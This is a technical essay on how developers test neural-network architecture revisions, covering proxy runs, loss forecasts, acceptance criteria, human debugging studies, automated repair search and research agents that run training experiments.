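For the roof network, the developer would refit the last layer on photographs in which watermarks are equally common on damaged and undamaged roofs. If the errors disappear on new photographs, the network doesn't need a new architecture. If the layer can't fit even the balanced photographs, the earlier layers have probably lost the signs of damage. If the layer fits the balanced photographs but fails on new ones, there may be too few photographs. The test can't evaluate a revision that changes the inputs or the earlier layers, because it leaves both as they were.

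A synthetic task is a better test for a new component. To test recall, for example, a developer can train a small network on sequences such as "a 7, c 2, f 9, c" and ask for the next symbol, which should be 2. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli, Thomas and colleagues used several such tasks, including recall and compression, to compare designs before training them on text. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and found that a design's scores on the small tasks correlated with its perplexity on text.

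This correlation helps in choosing which of many designs to try next. It is weaker evidence for any single revision, because the real model may fail for a reason that the synthetic task leaves out. Failure on a synthetic task doesn't always rule out an architecture either. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer failed at multiplication with ordinary training but succeeded with a different training method, so rejecting the architecture after the first result would have been a mistake.

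### Small proxy runs

A proxy run trains the whole revised design, but with fewer weights or less data. For Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, the developers ran some of their tests on a model with 3 billion weights, half a billion of them active for each token. When designing SmolLM3, Hugging Face followed the rule that if a change hurts at small scale, the developer can confidently rule it out for the large model. If it helps, the developer should train for longer, and on a model closer to the final one, before relying on it.

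Several cases support the second half of the rule. HybridNorm improved Zhao and colleagues' models at 1.2 billion weights, but training with it failed at 3 billion. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* describes a test of 8-bit training, which rounds numbers coarsely so that each step runs faster. The method seemed to reach a given loss sooner only early in training, so a short run would have made it look better than a longer one. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a language model with about a trillion weights, also says that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows.

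The first half of the rule is less safe. Hugging Face's own playbook notes that scientific papers from arXiv can make small models worse, especially because the writing is so specialised. A larger model might have room to learn from them. The developer should ask why the change hurts. A layer that throws away needed detail will do so at any size, but a small model may lack the capacity to benefit from difficult data. The learning rate may also be wrong for the new design, or the proxy's code may differ in some detail from the full model's. Microsoft AI found that such a detail mattered in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small "expert" layers. The best method for spreading tokens among the experts could depend on whether the code dropped tokens when an expert was full.

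The rule also doesn't cover changes that make no difference at small scale. Marin's 8-billion-weight model had very few spikes in training without QK-norm, so a test at that size would have given little reason to add it, but the 32-billion-weight model needed it.

The 8-billion-weight model had a similar problem, which appeared only late in training. Marin had left out z-loss, a small penalty on the size of the model's raw output scores, because training was stable. After almost 5 trillion tokens, the team lowered the learning rate much further than before, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the training loss slowly began to rise. Resetting the optimizer's state did not help, and neither did removing weight decay, a standard rule that shrinks weights during training. The team then tracked the size of the weights in each layer and found that those in the output layer were growing out of control. Adding z-loss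 fixed the problem, which a short run at a high learning rate would not have exposed.

A developer can partly cover such cases by testing the proxy under harsher conditions than the real run, such as a much higher learning rate. Earlier researchers reproduced the growth of attention scores in small models this way. A rule for neutral results also helps. ClassicLarry's guide to experiments on Marin's mixture-of-experts models, *Update moe/README.md and agent.md*, lets the team adopt changes that make training more robust even if the loss stays the same at small scale. Marin's latest model has both QK-norm and z-loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a version of QK-norm with a fixed multiplier, which can't grow during training as learned gains can.

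### Using several sizes

Training the old and new designs at several sizes can show whether a benefit grows or shrinks with scale, which a single proxy can't. ClassicLarry's guide turns this into a test with two gates. To pass the first, the new design must beat the old one at two small sizes, whose baseline runs took 0.6 and 2.8 hours on a small group of Google's processors. To pass the second, it must also win at two larger sizes, and a curve through all four results must predict a lower loss than the baseline's at 10²¹ and 10²³ operations. The four runs together use about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.04% of a 10²³-operation run.

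The guide measures the benefit as a saving in time. If L_old and L_new are the losses after the same amount of computation, then roughly

speedup = ((L_old − 1.6) / (L_new − 1.6))^10.6 × (speed_new / speed_old),

where speed means tokens per second. The 1.6 is the loss that Marin assumes no amount of compute could beat, and the exponent comes from the curve for the old design. In the guide's example, the new design lowers the loss from 3.43 to 3.40 but runs 10% slower. It needs about 16% less computation to reach 3.43, and after allowing for the slower speed, it gets there about 7% faster.

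Noise matters a great deal because the exponent is large. At this size, a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to about a 6% difference in speed, and changing the seed alone can shift the loss by that much. With one run per size, a change that has no effect has about a 1 in 2 chance of looking better at each size, so about 1 in 16 such changes would look better at all four. A team that tests 50 of them should expect about three to do so, although the projected losses might rule some of those out. Repeating the runs for the few changes that pass would take relatively little compute.

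Microsoft AI uses a related measure, efficiency gain, which is the compute the old design would need to reach the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used. A value of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more. The developers compared their design, in which every second layer is a mixture of experts, with one that used experts in every layer. The alternative scored 1.03 when they measured compute in operations but 0.82 when they measured it in training time, so they kept their own design. A single average can also hide large differences between abilities. Increasing the number of experts from 256 to 1,024 gave a gain of 1.35 on the weighted average of their tests, but only 1.13 on the multilingual ones.

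These comparisons still use fewer training tokens per active weight than the real run. Microsoft AI mostly tested architectures at 100 to 200, while its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. The learning rate also has to change with model size and training length. According to Marin's fitted formula, which Dial gives, a model four times as wide, trained on a hundred times as many tokens with the same batch size, should have about an eighth of the learning rate.

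Some teams make their proxies large enough to release. Sirovatka and colleagues trained models with 6 billion and 26 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens each, as steps towards one with 400 billion. By the usual estimate of 6 × N × D, the two smaller models together took about 18% as much compute as the large one, which would be a lot of compute for a test alone. The large model also used a new method of balancing its experts, which the team had not tested on the smaller ones.

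Choosing training data needs a different design because there are too many possible mixtures to compare in pairs. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin divided its data into 200 groups by topic and quality, ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures, and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark scores from the share of each group. Marin could use the regression to choose a mixture that nobody has tried. However, the estimates are for small models, so the arXiv problem applies here too.

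### Evaluations that separate two small models

A proxy run is wasted if the evaluation can't distinguish the two models. Before the run, the developer can calculate Heineman and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark, using existing models of the proxy's size that differ in their training data, and keep the benchmarks with high ratios.

Heineman and colleagues also found three ways to improve a weak benchmark: averaging the scores of several checkpoints, dropping the noisiest subtasks, or measuring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct answers. Measuring probability helps because counting misses gradual progress. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong answer stays at 0.35. The model still gets the question wrong, but its loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 1.20.

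Microsoft AI relies on loss for similar reasons. Its developers compare models on nearly 40 private sets of text and give coding half the total weight. They found that small formatting details could distort ordinary benchmarks. One programming test, for example, mixes two conventions for ending a line, and a model's score can depend on which convention was more common in its training data.

Yet a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. Hugging Face notes that models trained on Wikipedia have a lower loss than models trained on web pages because Wikipedia's text is easier to predict. Losses also aren't comparable between models with different tokenizers, which matters for anyone revising how a model encodes numbers.

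The Marin team used short training runs to choose data for the end of its 8-billion-weight run. In each test, it took the partly trained model and lowered the learning rate while training on a mix of about 70% usual data and 30% data from the source being tested. Sources that people consider high quality, such as Wikipedia, lowered the loss on similar text but made the model worse at general tasks. The team thinks this happened because they contained too few questions and answers. When it split the 30% equally between a high-quality source and FLAN, a collection of written tasks, most of the runs improved on both measures. Using FLAN for the whole 30% gave worse results than adding no new data.

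A reasonable compromise is to use the loss on correct answers in the smallest runs and add the real task once the models are large enough to do it. The evaluation code also needs checking. Hugging Face advises reproducing the published scores of known models before training anything, since a mistake in that code would affect every later decision.

### Transplants and warm starts

Proxy runs use a smaller model. A developer who already has a large trained model can instead keep its size and replace only one part. In *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) call this grafting and apply it to diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps.

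Grafting has two stages. The researchers first train the new component on its own to imitate the old one, by minimising

‖g_new(z) − g_old(z)‖²,

where z is the activations that reach the component and g is its output. They then put the new component into the network and train everything together for a short time. Without the first stage, the rest of the network would suddenly receive values unlike anything it was trained on.

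In a method called grafting, researchers replaced some of the attention layers in a trained image generator with convolutions or forms of attention that need less compute, and also changed other layers. Many of the resulting networks had an FID between 2.38 and 2.64, compared with 2.27 for the original. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Each design needed less than 2% of the original training compute. In a larger text-to-image model, grafting made generation 1.43 times as fast and lowered the score on a test of following instructions by less than 2%.

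These are good results for making a model faster, where the new component should do the same job as the old one. A repair is harder to test this way because, if the old component caused the failure, the first stage trains the new one to reproduce that failure, and only the short second stage can remove it. A graft that fixes the failure is encouraging, but one that doesn't may only have needed more training.

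Warm starts have a similar bias towards the old design. Larchenko and colleagues' robot model hardly used its new registers at first, probably because the existing weights already had another solution. Marin's later experiments with z-loss show this more clearly. Adding z-loss to the partly trained model stopped the output layer's weights from growing. In models that had z-loss from the beginning, it made those weights larger and shrank the scale of the normalisation just before them. The penalty was useful either way, but a developer studying the warm-started model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how z-loss works in a model trained from scratch.

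Sometimes a warm start is the only affordable way to train the final model. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a language model with 120 billion weights trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. It began as a small ordinary network, which Shravan expanded into mixture-of-experts models with 5, 9 and then 120 billion weights, starting each from the trained weights of the one before. The number of weights active for each token rose only from 1.78 to 5.93 billion. If the final model will start from trained weights anyway, a warm-started test is more realistic than one from scratch.

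A warm-started revision also needs a control in which the old design continues training from the same checkpoint with the same data and learning rates. The Marin and robot experiments lacked this control.

### Predicting the loss of the full run

Even a revision that has passed every smaller test can go wrong in the full run. If the developers have predicted the loss, they can notice the problem in time to act.

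Marin's work on mixture-of-experts models shows how to make such a prediction. The team chose six compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, trained models of several sizes at each, and kept the best result for each budget. A curve fitted to those results was

L(C) = 1.6 + 95.18 × C^(−0.0941),

where C is the number of operations and L is the average loss on Paloma, a benchmark with many kinds of text. At 10²¹ operations, the curve gives 2.606, and the model that Marin trained at that size reached 2.599.

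The next test was a model with 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active, trained with 10²³ operations, more than 300 times the largest budget used for the curve. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the team's published forecast as 2.252. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the final loss was within 1% of that, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. Marin's forecast was even closer for Delphi, an earlier series of ordinary transformers. Marin's *About Delphi* reports an error of at most 0.2% for a model with 25 billion weights, again based on experiments with 300 times less compute.

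On this curve, an error of 1% corresponds to about 45% more or less compute, and even 0.2% corresponds to about 7%. A forecast this accurate can expose a serious fault, such as a bug that makes a large model train like a much smaller one, but its error would hide a 10% saving in compute from a revision. Confirming an improvement of that size still requires comparing the two designs.

The forecast also depends on the assumed minimum loss of 1.6. A curve through only the smallest and largest of Marin's six results gives about 2.25 at 10²³ operations if the minimum is 1.6 and about 2.29 if it is 1.8, a difference of nearly 2%. This is why the intermediate check at 10²¹ was valuable and why a revised architecture needs its own curve. The revision might change how quickly the loss falls, and the error from using the old design's curve would then grow with the model.

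Publishing the forecast before the run prevents the team from adjusting the curve afterwards. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, which Marin joined in 2025, announced a public prediction of the next model's Paloma score. Hall wrote in early September, a couple of weeks into the run, that the run was matching the team's predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens.

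Loss forecasts don't directly predict whether the model will have a particular ability. For Delphi, Marin predicted benchmark scores in two steps, combining a curve for compute with relationships between the abilities of existing models. The same approach could work for the failure that prompted a revision, provided that some of the smaller models can already do the task, because there is no trend to fit if they all score zero.

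### The acceptance test

Hugging Face considers a change safe to adopt if it improves a target ability or brings another benefit, such as speed or stability, without hurting performance by more than an acceptable amount. A repair should meet stricter conditions because the developer also claims to know what caused the failure.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The original failure is gone | Use fresh examples that played no part in the diagnosis, the revision or the training |
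| The named mechanism has changed | Repeat on the new model the intervention that supported the hypothesis |
| Overall performance holds | Compare the models against a margin fixed before the test |
| No other group of cases is worse | Score each group separately, including cases with other possible shortcuts |
| The revision caused the gain | Retrain the old design with the same amount of training, and subtract its gain |

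If the failure doesn't occur in any of n fresh examples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 examples, that upper limit is about 3%, which may be too high for a medical model.

Developers can also be wrong about whether test examples are new to the model. Microsoft AI found that adding data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general knowledge, because collections of code on GitHub often contain copies of benchmarks. Leaked questions can also lower a score. Near the end of its 32-billion-weight run, Marin found that the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team had accidentally trained the model on the test questions in a different format, and it did badly when the standard prompt included unfamiliar tags. With the other format, its score looked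 much more reasonable. A developer who expected leaked questions only to raise scores would have looked for a fault in the model's mathematics.

To check the mechanism, the roof developer should again paste watermarks onto undamaged roofs and see whether the new network classifies them as damaged. If the errors have fallen but the watermark still changes the answer, something else caused the improvement, and the failure may return. A revision can also reduce the diagnosed problem and still perform badly, as with the vision transformer that had the fewest attention sinks and the worst scores.

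The condition about other groups is the easiest to skip. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars from country cars. The background and another object in the picture each match the type of car in most training images, so the network can use either as a shortcut. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. This is expected from the earlier calculation about deleted features, since the remaining shortcut still predicts the label and training gives it more weight.

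They found the same problem in photographs that nobody had arranged. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons contain a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding this watermark to other pictures affected nearly every modern vision model they tested. Some methods for reducing reliance on background or texture made the watermark's effect stronger. Their remedy trains several last layers on one shared network, disrupting a different shortcut for each, and combines the layers' outputs. This avoided the problem in their tests, but the developer has to know which shortcuts to disrupt.

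Fesser and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when their gates removed one kind of attention sink but another became far more common. Groups can also fare differently as a model grows, so a proxy run in which no group is worse off doesn't guarantee the same for the full model. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each to measure how the gaps between different kinds of test text change with compute. An average over all the text hides such gaps.

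A group's score can also get worse for harmless reasons. When Marin gave its 8-billion-weight model longer periods of falling learning rates, the loss improved on most web text but rose clearly on several collections of social media posts. This happened because those test texts ended with a space and the training texts did not. As the model got better at predicting text like its training data, the spaces at the end added more to its loss.

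Scores can also fall by chance. After Marin restarted the last phase of its 32-billion-weight run with cleaner mathematics data and better shuffling, the average over 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but six of the scores fell, four of them by 0.2 points or less. The other two drops were one answer out of 100 on COPA and 8 out of 273 on WSC, both within the range of chance. If a model gets about 80% of a group of examples right, reliably detecting a five-point drop takes about 1,000 examples from that group, or fewer if the developer compares the two models' answers question by question. With many groups, as with many internal features, a few will look different by chance, so the developer should retest any group that seems to have gotten worse on new examples before rejecting the revision.

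The control for ordinary retraining is the easiest to justify, because most of the gain in the DeepFuse experiment came from further training without any corrected maps. But it takes extra compute, so developers who have little to spare are likely to leave it out.

### A worked decision

In an invented example, a team is preparing a language model like SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights and a main training run of about 276,000 GPU-hours. The team's previous model often misquotes reference numbers from documents. The team has five possible revisions and 12,000 GPU-hours to test them.

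1. Interventions on the old model take an afternoon and refute the hypotheses behind two of the revisions.
2. The team tests the other three on a synthetic recall task, along with the old design. With three learning rates and five seeds for each, that is 60 runs of about one GPU-hour. One revision is no better than the old design at any learning rate, so the team drops it.
3. The team trains the old design and the two remaining revisions with 1 billion weights, using three seeds each. Nine runs at 300 GPU-hours take 2,700. Three seeds can reliably detect differences of about 2.3 times the seed noise. One revision raises the loss by more than that, and the team can explain why the same would happen at any size. The other quotes numbers more accurately, and its loss is unchanged.
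4. Four more runs of this size, with both designs at two higher learning rates, take 1,200 GPU-hours. Neither design becomes unstable.
5. The team trains the old design and the surviving revision at the full 3 billion weights for 100 billion tokens, with two seeds each. These runs take 8,000 GPU-hours and bring the total to 11,960.

The team can adopt the revision provisionally if it meets all five conditions of the acceptance test at this size. The team should record the loss and quoting accuracy it expects at several points in the main run, and test the finished model again.

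Whether the last comparison, which uses the most compute, is worthwhile depends on how late the team would otherwise discover a mistake. If a bad revision would ruin the whole main run, spending 8,000 GPU-hours on the test is worthwhile when it has at least a 3% chance of preventing this. If a forecast would reveal the fault after a tenth of the run, only about 28,000 GPU-hours would be lost, and the chance would have to be at least 29%. A good forecast therefore reduces the need for testing in advance, but only for faults that appear early. To check for a fault like the one in Marin's output layer, which appeared when the learning rate became very low, the team could take a checkpoint from one of the short runs and lower its learning rate all the way.

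With only 1,300 GPU-hours, the team could still run the interventions and the synthetic task. It would then have to choose the most promising revision and compare it with the old design at 1 billion weights, using two seeds for each. That comparison would take another 1,200 GPU-hours and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.8 times the noise. The team should therefore adopt the revision only if it leads to far fewer misquoted numbers.

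The team should also decide when to give up on a hypothesis. Suppose a hypothesis initially has a 50% chance of being right, and a revision based on a correct hypothesis works 60% of the time. After two independent revisions fail, the chance that the hypothesis is right falls to about 14%. At that point, another afternoon of interventions on the old model is probably a better use of time than a third revision.

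## The knowledge the work takes, and how far search and AI agents can supply it

The team in that example starts with five plausible revisions and someone who knows which interventions could rule them out. Getting that far takes knowing both how the network works and the domain the data come from, and few people know both. Developers have tried to supply this knowledge with software, first with programs that search possible revisions and more recently with AI agents that run the whole loop.

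### When one kind of knowledge is missing

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) describes a network from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow whose developer could not work out why its accuracy was so bad. The network had to sort inputs into two classes, but its last layer passed a single score, z, through softmax, which needs one score for each class. Softmax therefore gave exp(z) / exp(z) = 1 for every input, so the network always gave the same answer, whatever its weights were. The right function for a single score is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which can take any value between 0 and 1. Someone who knows what softmax does could see this fault in the code, but an expert on the data could have missed it even after studying the inputs for weeks.

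Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted a fault that takes knowledge of the data, rather than of the model, to diagnose. They used 1994 US census data to train models that predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The models were then unusually likely to predict a high income for people aged 38. They had learned correctly from the data, so checking their layers would not have revealed the fault. To suspect the data, a developer has to find it odd that people of 38 earn so much more than people of 37 or 39, and it helps to know that analysts often fill blanks with an average. One participant who saw the spike on a graph accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

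### Data scientists reading explanations

That participant was one of 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received the data, a trained model and one of two explanation tools, SHAP or a generalised additive model like the one for pneumonia. Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the exercise. Participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four questioned the spike at 38. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were three names for the same thing. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

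One of the six problems resembled repairing a model. Participants saw explanations for 20 people the model had misclassified, then had to suggest improvements. Eight of the 11 recognised that they could not do this effectively from so few cases. This fits what two engineers told Sun and colleagues in the 2023 interviews.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but considered it about as ready for use. Across all groups, only 18% rated its readiness as low. Participants could not run their own checks on the data, so the survey may exaggerate how easily data scientists accept a nonsensical explanation at work.

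To see whether experience helps, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to examine a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The experts began with hypotheses about the data and often wrote their own code to check them. The novices began with the SHAP plots and made up explanations to fit them. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, when in fact women were, and thought an individual prediction agreed with it.

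Several experts instead blamed SHAP, and trusted it less, when a problem in the data or the model made the plots look strange. Only two correctly distinguished the tool from the faults it had revealed. Someone trying to repair a model can do as much harm by dismissing a strange plot as by believing it, because the strangeness may be the best evidence of the fault.

Novices scored 80.9% on a quiz about the model, and experts scored 74.2%. The difference is slightly less than its standard error of about 7 points, so it isn't evidence that novices understood the model better. All the participants, including the "experts", were between 21 and 30, and the researchers classified them mainly by a test of AI literacy. Neither study had participants change and retrain a model, so both measured only the first part of the work.

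Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of participants and recruit again. In that round, 400 people did well on the literacy test, but interviews showed that most of them lacked the knowledge their scores suggested, and that they were using generative AI during the study. A language model can evidently supply correct answers about machine learning to people who cannot explain them.

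### Health workers changing the training data

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) studied people who knew the domain but not machine learning. In the study, 70 health workers, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicts diabetes. The original model was right for 80% of test patients. The model's data covered 768 patients and had obvious flaws, such as many zeros in several measurements. Participants could drop features, exclude patients outside a chosen range, or accept automatic corrections, and the software then retrained the model.

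Each participant saw one of three dashboards. One described the training data, with distributions, extreme values and a quality score. Another described the model, with SHAP importance scores and simple decision rules. The third combined them.

| Dashboard | Participants | Raised the accuracy | Manual attempts that raised it | Automatic attempts that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 25 | 59.25% | 64% | 43% |
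| Model | 27 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 88.8% | 75% | 59% |

Bhattacharya and colleagues probably swapped either the group sizes or the percentages here, since no whole number of people out of 25 gives 59.25%, but 16 out of 27 does, and 10 out of 25 gives 40%. In any case, the difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant, whereas the combined dashboard did significantly better than each of the others.

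Even that result may partly reflect who finished the task. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left tasks or questions incomplete. The combined dashboard was the most demanding and had the smallest final group, so its less determined users may have dropped out. Participants also kept the best of several attempts, all scored on the same test patients, so some improvements would be due to luck. Every group received explanations, so the study doesn't show how much health workers could have done with the controls alone.

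Manual changes succeeded more often than automatic ones with every dashboard. This suggests that the health workers contributed knowledge that the general-purpose corrections lacked, although they chose when to use each method. In interviews with 30 other health workers, 16 found explanations of the model insufficient on their own. One reported not understanding why the accuracy had gone up and the explanations had changed. Such a person can improve the data but would have trouble choosing the next change after a failure. Several interviewees feared making the model worse, and some suggested that colleagues should approve each change.

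The task also scored only accuracy, so a correction like the one to the pneumonia model's asthma rule would have counted as a failure.

### Searching without a diagnosis

If a network trains quickly, its developer could skip the diagnosis and let a program try revisions until one works. In *Repairing DNN Architecture*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) tested this on 30 faulty networks. Nine came from Stack Overflow; of 58 faulty programs that others had collected, the researchers kept only those whose fault and fix they could reproduce. The other 21 were working networks that a tool called DeepCrime had deliberately damaged, for example by lowering the learning rate or removing an activation function. The researchers excluded damage that had little effect and damage that ruined a network almost completely.

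They compared four methods. Random search tries settings at random. HEBO and BOHB use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick settings that look promising or whose results are uncertain. These three methods could change nine kinds of setting, including the layers, the loss and the learning rate. AutoTrainer comes closer to diagnosis. It monitors training for five symptoms, such as gradients that shrink almost to zero, and tries a fixed list of remedies for the symptom it finds.

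Each method had a budget of 10, 20 or 50 times as long as the faulty network took to train, and the researchers repeated every search ten times. They guided the searches with one part of the test data and scored the results on the other. Their main measure was

improvement rate = (M_patch − M_fault) / (M_fix − M_fault),

where M_fault is the faulty network's score, M_patch is its score after the automatic repair, and M_fix is its score after the known correct repair. One Stack Overflow network scored 0.45 with its faults and 1.00 after the correct repair. HEBO raised it to 0.85 on average, so its improvement rate was 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.

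With a budget of 20 trainings, the median improvement rate was 0.55 for both random search and HEBO, 0.45 for BOHB and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. Larger budgets helped the first three but made little difference to AutoTrainer. The number of cases in which random search found a statistically significant improvement rose from 14 with a budget of 10 trainings to 17 with 20 and 23 with 50.

HEBO and BOHB don't diagnose anything, so their failure to beat random search isn't evidence against diagnosis. AutoTrainer is the only method of the four that looks for a cause, and its median result was low, but its results varied widely. It raised one classifier of handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.99, while random search reached only 0.43 on average. When the fault was outside its short list, it usually achieved little, and it lowered one news classifier from 0.30 to 0.12. The study is therefore good evidence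 that five symptoms and a fixed list of remedies are too few, but it provides little evidence about a developer who can form a new hypothesis for each network.

The developer also learns very little about the fault from a successful search. Successful repairs by random search, HEBO and BOHB changed around 80% to 90% of the settings, far more than the correct repairs did. Kim and colleagues point out that these repairs nearly always included the right kinds of change, but a repair that changes almost everything will do so by chance. To find out which change mattered, the developer would have to undo the changes one at a time and retrain after each.

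Kim and colleagues conclude that every method fails on larger models. They base this on two faults in one image classifier, which has 27 settings and is tiny by current standards. On a third fault in the same classifier, AutoTrainer raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 that the correct repair reached, while the three search methods produced no improvement.

Random search gets harder as the number of settings grows. Suppose a network works only if every setting is in an acceptable range, and each randomly chosen setting has an 80% chance of being in range. With 15 settings, about the average in the study, 0.8¹⁵ = 3.5% of random networks work, and 20 attempts have a 51% chance of finding one. With 27 settings, only 0.24% work, and the chance falls to about 5%. If a diagnosis narrows the fault to three settings and the developer leaves the others alone, about half of all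 attempts succeed.

Search can't find a repair that isn't among its options, however long it runs. One of the Stack Overflow networks had badly prepared input data as well as two wrong settings. The correct repair raised its score from 0.10 to 0.99, but no method averaged more than 0.13, presumably because none of them could change how the data were prepared.

DeepDiagnosis, Wardat and colleagues' tool, contains more knowledge of the mechanism than AutoTrainer. It monitors training for eight symptoms and uses a decision tree to suggest a cause. It identified the faulty softmax after 35 seconds, while AutoTrainer took more than eight minutes on the same network, treated it for inactive neurons and failed. But most of the symptoms have several possible causes. If the weights stop changing, the learning rate may be too low, the optimizer may be wrong, the starting weights may be bad, or the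 loss or last activation function may not suit the task. The tool's test for improper data only checks whether the values lie between −1 and 1, so it would not detect a set of ages wrongly recorded as 38.

### AI agents that run the loop

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can edit code, start a training run, read the result and decide what to try next. It can therefore make changes that nobody listed beforehand, including changes to how the data are prepared.

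Several groups gave agents this loop in 2026. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with classical search on a small language model. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests newer agents on a wider range of goals in much the same setting. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent for ten weeks as it redesigns an image network. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes agents that further trained a model with 30 billion weights for a public competition.

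| Study | Experiments | Compute for each | Gain | Whether the gain held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | About 300 per search | 5 minutes on one GPU | From 0.991 to 0.977 bits per byte | The main comparison used one small model |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 100 per search | 10 minutes on one GPU | From 50 to 13 million weights at similar quality | Combined ideas still helped in a one-hour run |
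| Safdar and Saadeldin | About 100 in sequence | 2.5 hours (median) | From 69.7% to 96.6% on small images | Some settings reversed, and 2 of 18 ideas passed on ImageNet |
| *A-Evolve-Training* | 4 rounds of 8 agents | Further training of a 30-billion-weight model | A score of 0.86, against 0.87 for the leader | Later internal gains did not carry over |

Ferreira and colleagues gave each method 24 hours of GPU time with three seeds and compared the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text (lower is better). An agent that could only choose values for 14 settings reached 0.990, hardly better than the starting point and worse than random search at 0.987. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 that could edit the training code freely reached 0.9770. This tied with the best classical method, TPE, which favours settings similar to those that have worked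 so far and reached 0.9768, because the standard deviations were at least 0.0019.

Some methods based on language models did not learn from their failures. In two versions of one such method, 48% and 61% of runs ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search, even though the language model could see every earlier result. The best method was Centaur, a hybrid in which a classical algorithm keeps track of the search and a language model can replace the algorithm's proposal in 30% of the runs. It reached 0.9739 with Opus 4.6.

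Chen and colleagues obtained a very different ranking in October. Their agents used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra and had nine goals, such as using the fewest weights or the least memory while keeping the model's quality above a threshold. TPE came last of the seven methods in the Opus 5 comparison. It reduced the model from 50.3 million weights to 26.4 million, while the agents reduced it to between 13.2 and 17.8 million. One of the agents' ideas was to apply the same layer several times, as the Universal Transformer does. TPE could not find this because it could only adjust a fixed list of settings. The agents were also newer, but the two studies together suggest that classical search does as well as agents when adjusting the listed settings is enough to reach the solution, and that agents do much better when it isn't.

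More elaborate organisation did not reliably improve results. A plain loop, in which one agent tests one change at a time and keeps it if it helps, ranked second with both language models. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first with Opus 5. With GPT-6 Astra, it did far worse than the plain loop and used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average.

The gains held up in a somewhat longer run. Chen and colleagues used the agents' discoveries in a new search for the best model quality, then trained the resulting model for an hour instead of ten minutes. With equal computation, its training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original design. The difference is several times the variation between random seeds that researchers have measured in small language models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model was no larger than the original, and an hour-long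 run at this scale is weak evidence of how the design would perform in a run of several weeks.

### Whether the agents diagnosed anything

Safdar and Saadeldin give the most detailed record of how an agent chooses its experiments. Their agent worked on a vision transformer with an unusual form of attention, which compares channels (the different kinds of pattern the network records) instead of places in the image. It ran one experiment at a time and used about 2,400 GPU-hours in all. If a change improved accuracy, the agent kept it; otherwise, it went back to the previous best version.

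The agent's first successful change added a standard component, a small feed-forward network, to each attention block. This raised accuracy by 21.4 points, about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. By its fourteenth idea, the agent had mostly run out of useful changes, and only 6 of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The standard error of one accuracy score on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about 0.2 points at this level of accuracy, so some of those six were probably luck.

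The researchers then gave the agent access to scientific papers and allowed more changes to the code. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy improved from 95.1% to 96.6%. Several parts of the workflow changed at once, so access to the papers may not be the only cause of these increases.

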